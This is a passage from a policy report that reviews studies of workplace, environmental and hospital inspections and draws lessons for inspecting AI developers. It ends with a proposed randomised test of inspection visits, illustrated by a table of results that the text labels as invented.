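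The California study wasn't quite a randomised trial. The researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had drawn but not the full list it had drawn them from, so they chose the comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. The U.S. Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence as moderate. The study also covered only single-site firms.

The federal programme described in the section on choosing targets was a true lottery, with 13,251 workplaces in the sample. According to Arnold Ventures, workplaces drawn for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries in that year and the next three, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). OSHA visited only about 80% of the workplaces it had drawn, and the estimated fall was 4% for those it visited. It also visited 24% of the workplaces it had not drawn within three years, which probably hid part of the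 effect. The 9% fall that Johnson and colleagues published for the same programme covers five years, and the team had also worked on correcting for those later visits. Inspections probably prevented injuries, but the size of the effect depends on the analysis.

A smaller experiment in Norway measured violations rather than injuries. In 2007 the country's environmental agency began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics, which it had largely ignored until then. It chose firms at random from a list of nearly 2,000 importers, giving more weight to those that could do more harm. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed 534 checks from the first three years. Officials visited the firm for 114 of these checks, and for the other 420 the firm filled in the agency's form itself.

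Among firms that the agency hadn't checked the year before, 41% had at least one violation, compared with 26% of those it had checked. The difference is 15 percentage points, with an interval of about 7 to 23. Visits cut the later violation rate by 28 points, and forms cut it by 12.

The agency didn't record how serious each violation was, so most of the violations in these figures could be trivial. Most of the checks were self-audits, and some firms may have learned to fill in the form better rather than follow the rules.

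### What more visits do

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which the researchers and Gujarat's environmental regulator doubled the inspection rate for a random group of industrial plants. The extra inspections also had to be assigned at random, so officials couldn't send them to the plants where they expected problems. The plants' compliance improved only slightly.

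In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues (2014) reported that these plants' chance of an inspection more than doubled, as did their chance of a citation for breaking pollution limits. By these usual measures of an inspectorate's activity, the experiment was a success, but the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

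The explanation is that officials already focused their inspections on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Those plants could get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got less than one. The regulator also kept its costly penalties mainly for extreme polluters. A random extra inspection therefore usually reached a plant that polluted less and was less likely to face a costly penalty, and on average it cost the plant about half as much as an ordinary inspection did.

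Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits to plants officials chose themselves cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would. This figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, but it is good evidence for letting experienced inspectors use their judgement. The regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, which limited the officials' judgement, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions. The experiment tested extra random visits, so it doesn't show that more visits are useless. Extra visits to well-chosen plants might have achieved more.

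The Norwegian agency also tried a cheaper approach. It wrote to a random group of importers to say that it would carry out more checks and to remind them that it could report serious violations to the police. The agency later found violations at 41% of the firms that got the letter and 33% of those that didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and it shrank to two percentage points when Telle adjusted for the year and the type of firm.

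Some firms may not have read the letter, but Telle suggests another explanation. The agency normally warns a firm after a first violation and punishes it only if it ignores the warning. A firm can therefore wait until it is caught and then comply, with little risk of punishment. It even has a reason not to learn the rules. This would explain why checks worked in Norway but the threat of checks did not.

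### What inspectors don't see

The Norwegian agency also used its lottery to assign firms to a visit or a self-audit, with the same form for both. Officials found violations at 54% of the firms they visited, but only 30% of the self-audits revealed any, a difference of 24 points (interval about 14 to 34). Because assignment was random, violations should have been equally common in both groups, so the self-audits missed about 44% of the firms with violations. Telle couldn't determine whether those firms lied or misunderstood the rules.

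Even an honest measurement can mislead if the company knows when it will happen. Many American air-quality sites measure particle pollution on only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days. Between 2001 and 2013, pollution in the areas around 1,193 of these sites was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days (interval about 0.8% to 2.4%).

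The monitoring days weren't chosen at random, but a six-day cycle doesn't line up with the working week, and there is no obvious reason for the weather to follow it. The pollution gap between days on and off the six-day schedule didn't appear at sites that measured every day, and it disappeared when a site that measured every sixth day closed. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the EPA's annual standard.

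Breaking the standard brings tougher rules for factories and can cost an area its federal highway money, so local governments also have a motive to keep pollution low on monitored days. On those days, they were about 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou couldn't observe which factories cut back, but counties with many wood-product manufacturers were more likely to have large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. These plants run at about 60% of capacity, so they can easily move work to another day, whereas a coal power station runs around the clock.

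Measuring more often seemed to help. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Another option is to measure on random dates, but Zou points out that staff have to collect and analyse the filters, and that local governments might leak the dates.

The operator of a monitor can switch it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for suspicious shutdowns and found clusters of them in 14 metropolitan areas.

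### Better scores without better care

Health care has many inspections but very little good evidence about them. *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016), a review for the Cochrane research network, searched for studies up to June 2015 and found only two that met its criteria.

In a randomised trial of 20 South African public hospitals, those inspected against accreditation standards raised their compliance score from 48% to 78% in two years, while the others stayed at 43%. The estimated effect was between 23 and 37 percentage points. The inspected hospitals improved much less on eight indicators of the quality of care, where the median improvement was 2.4%. The trial didn't measure deaths or patients' health.

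The other study followed infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, in English hospitals before and after an inspection programme. Three months into the programme, there were an estimated 100 fewer cases per quarter, but the confidence interval ran from 221 fewer to 21 more. The two-year estimate was 70 more cases, with an even wider interval. Infections had already been falling, and hospitals were also fighting them in several other ways. Flodgren and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence from both studies as very low, so the studies are weak evidence either way on whether inspections work.

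### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the inspected organisations stood to lose and what they could do about it. Some entries in this table are judgements, because the researchers didn't measure all four points.

| Who was inspected | Chance of a visit | Likely penalty | Could inspectors see what mattered? | Did the organisation know how to fix it? |
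|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian firms | Low | Fines | Mostly, because many hazards are visible | Usually, once an inspector pointed it out |
| Gujarat plants | Under one visit a year for half, up to ten for the dirtiest | Heavy, but mainly for extreme polluters | Partly | Probably, but at a cost |
| Norwegian importers | About 10% a year for any check, much less for a visit | A warning first | Better on a visit than on a form | Perhaps not before the first check |
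| American counties | Certain, on known dates | Tougher rules and lost highway money | Only on monitored days | Yes, by cutting back for a day |
| South African hospitals | Certain | No accreditation | The standards, but hardly patients' health | For many of the standards |

In California and Norway, inspectors visited firms that were rarely inspected and may not have known about their problems. A first visit could therefore reveal these problems, and many were probably cheap to fix.

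The extra visits in Gujarat raised the chance of an inspection but not the chance of a heavy penalty. This fits the evidence on escalating penalties and the experiment with Gujarat's auditors, in which honest reports mainly changed the behavior of the plants with the most to fear from the regulator.

American counties had a strong reason to act, but only on the days that were measured. The hospitals had a similar reason to concentrate on the standards they were measured against. Both responded to what was measured, so the quality of the measurement limited the quality of the result.

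### What carries over to AI developers

The 9% reduction at the Californian firms is a poor guide to how much inspections would reduce AI incidents. Those firms had 34 employees on average, and for some of them the inspector may have been the only safety specialist to visit in years. A frontier developer employs many people who know more about its models than any inspector does, so inspectors will teach it little about AI. They may still teach it something about keeping records and handling alerts.

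Fines also matter less to companies as rich as AI developers. If the regulator always starts with a warning, as in Norway, the cheapest policy for a developer is to wait until it is caught before complying. That is tolerable for a missing signature, but the first violation of a safeguard against catastrophe may cause the damage, so the law should allow a serious penalty or an order to stop for a first violation.

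The main advantage of Gujarat's officials was their skill in choosing which companies to visit. An AI inspectorate has little use for that skill in choosing companies, because it has six and all of them need visits, but it would help inspectors choose which processes to examine within each company. They would need good information to do this, and at first they would know less about AI developers than Gujarat's regulator knew about its plants.

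The findings on evasion probably apply best to AI developers, because they depend least on the industry. A developer's risk report is a kind of self-audit, and the Norwegian forms missed many violations that visitors found. Developers could also schedule some work around an announced visit, as a wood-product plant can. A small experiment with weak containment could easily wait until the inspectors have left, but a training run that takes months, like the power station, is too expensive to pause for a week.

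A log that the company can't edit would give AI inspectors an advantage over the EPA by letting them check every day afterwards. They should treat gaps in the log as seriously as bad entries.

The hardest problem is that the worst AI harms are rare. Levine and colleagues could count injuries because people get hurt at dangerous workplaces every year. Six AI developers might go a decade without a catastrophe, whether or not anyone inspects them. An AI inspectorate would have to measure how well companies follow their procedures instead. The South African hospitals show that this can improve a great deal while the results the procedures are meant to produce hardly change.

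### A test with six companies

An inspectorate with only six companies can learn more by comparing processes within each company than by inspecting three companies and ignoring the other three. *A multi-dimensional incomplete stepped-wedge trial design* (White, Mgawadere and Naidoo, 2023) describes a similar approach in health care, in which trials of clinical audits test several standards inside each hospital or clinic. In a stepped-wedge trial, every group eventually gets the treatment, starting at a randomly chosen time. A trial in Malawi, *Standards-based audit to improve quality of maternal and newborn care*, used this design in 2018 and 2019, with up to four standards at each facility. These were audits rather than inspections by a regulator, but the same method could work for inspecting AI developers.

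An AI inspectorate could do it in four steps:

1. At each company, inspectors pick two processes that they would be happy to visit in either order.
2. A coin toss decides which one gets a visit this year. The other waits until next year.
3. Inspectors draw the week of the visit at random from the first 20 weeks of the year.
4. In the last 20 weeks, analysts who don't know how the coin fell check records from both processes and compare them with the year before.

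The gap between the visit and the check gives the company time to fix what inspectors found. The analysts should use automatic computer records instead of counting the incidents a company reports. Otherwise, an inspection that led staff to report more incidents honestly would look like a failure, just as better injury logs made American factories look more dangerous.

The table shows invented results for one year. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of records that break a requirement.

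| Company | Visited process | Waiting process | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | −9 | −3 | −6 |
| Birch | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Cedar | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Elm | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Fir | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Oak | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| **Average** | **−4.7** | **−1.7** | **−3.0** |

The visited processes improved by 4.7 points and the waiting processes by 1.7, so the estimated effect of the visits is 3 points. An inspectorate that looked only at the visited processes would credit its visits with the full 4.7.

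If the visits had no effect, the coins decided only which process went into which column, so each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Six coins can land in 64 ways, and only three of those make the differences add up to −18 or less, as they do here. The chance of getting a result at least this good by luck is therefore 3 in 64, or about 5%.

That evidence is encouraging but limited. With two pairs of processes per company, two years would produce 24 comparisons. If visits made no difference, the chance of the visited process doing better in 18 or more of them would be about 1%.

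Because the visit dates are random, the inspectorate can also test whether companies behave differently when inspectors are there. Suppose each company knows the week of its visit in advance, and analysts later rank all 20 weeks by how quickly staff read alerts. If staff did nothing special, the visit week has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first, so one such result could easily be luck. If the visit week ranked first at three or more of the six companies, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 450, the inspectorate should give less notice.

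### Where the test could mislead

Inspecting one of a developer's safety processes may also improve another. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) studied this kind of effect using the federal lottery for workplace inspections. An inspection at one site of a company cut the rate of serious injuries at its other sites by 2.2% over the next four years. At its other sites in the same region, the rate fell by 7.7%, close to the drop of about 9% at the inspected site. There was no clear effect on other companies nearby.

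Two processes at an AI developer may share a building, a manager and some engineers, so the spillover could be large. If a visit cut faults by four points in the inspected process and three in the other, the test would show an effect of only one point. The inspectorate might conclude that its visits were nearly useless even though they had reduced faults in both processes.

The test can also overstate the effect of a visit. Suppose Alder moves two engineers from the waiting process to the visited one. Faults fall by three points in the visited process and rise by three in the waiting one. The test then shows an effect of six points, although the company as a whole is no better. Publishing both columns of the table would show this. Choosing processes run by different teams would reduce both problems, but probably wouldn't remove them.

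Sample size is another difficulty. If about 10% of records are faulty, an estimate from a sample of 100 can easily be wrong by six points either way, enough to hide the effects in the table. A sample of 1,000 reduces the error to about two points. Six companies with two processes each, over two years, would require 24,000 records. Tracing them by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take 8,000 hours.

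The test therefore has to rely on facts that software can check, such as whether somebody read an alert within a day, but not whether they understood it. It also doesn't work for decisions that a company makes only a few times a year, such as whether to release a model, and those may matter most. Inspectors should keep tracing a smaller number of cases by hand, and worry if the automatic scores improve while the results of the traced cases don't.

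Safety has to come before the experiment. If a whistleblower reports a serious problem in a process that is waiting for inspection, inspectors should go at once. The analysts should still count that process as waiting, because dropping such processes would remove the cases where something went wrong. The visit will make the measured effect smaller, as later visits to workplaces that weren't drawn probably did in the federal lottery. The draw should also exclude any process the inspectorate already believes is dangerous.

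Finally, the test compares two processes under the same inspectorate, so it can't measure the effect of having an inspectorate at all. Both processes at Alder may be better run because either could be inspected next. Levine acknowledged that the California study likewise couldn't measure how the threat of a visit affected other workplaces. For AI, the nearest substitute would be to compare logs from the first years of inspections with logs from before they began. Many other things will have changed by then, and the comparison will be impossible if developers have deleted the old logs. A law that creates an inspectorate should therefore require developers to keep those logs from the day it passes.
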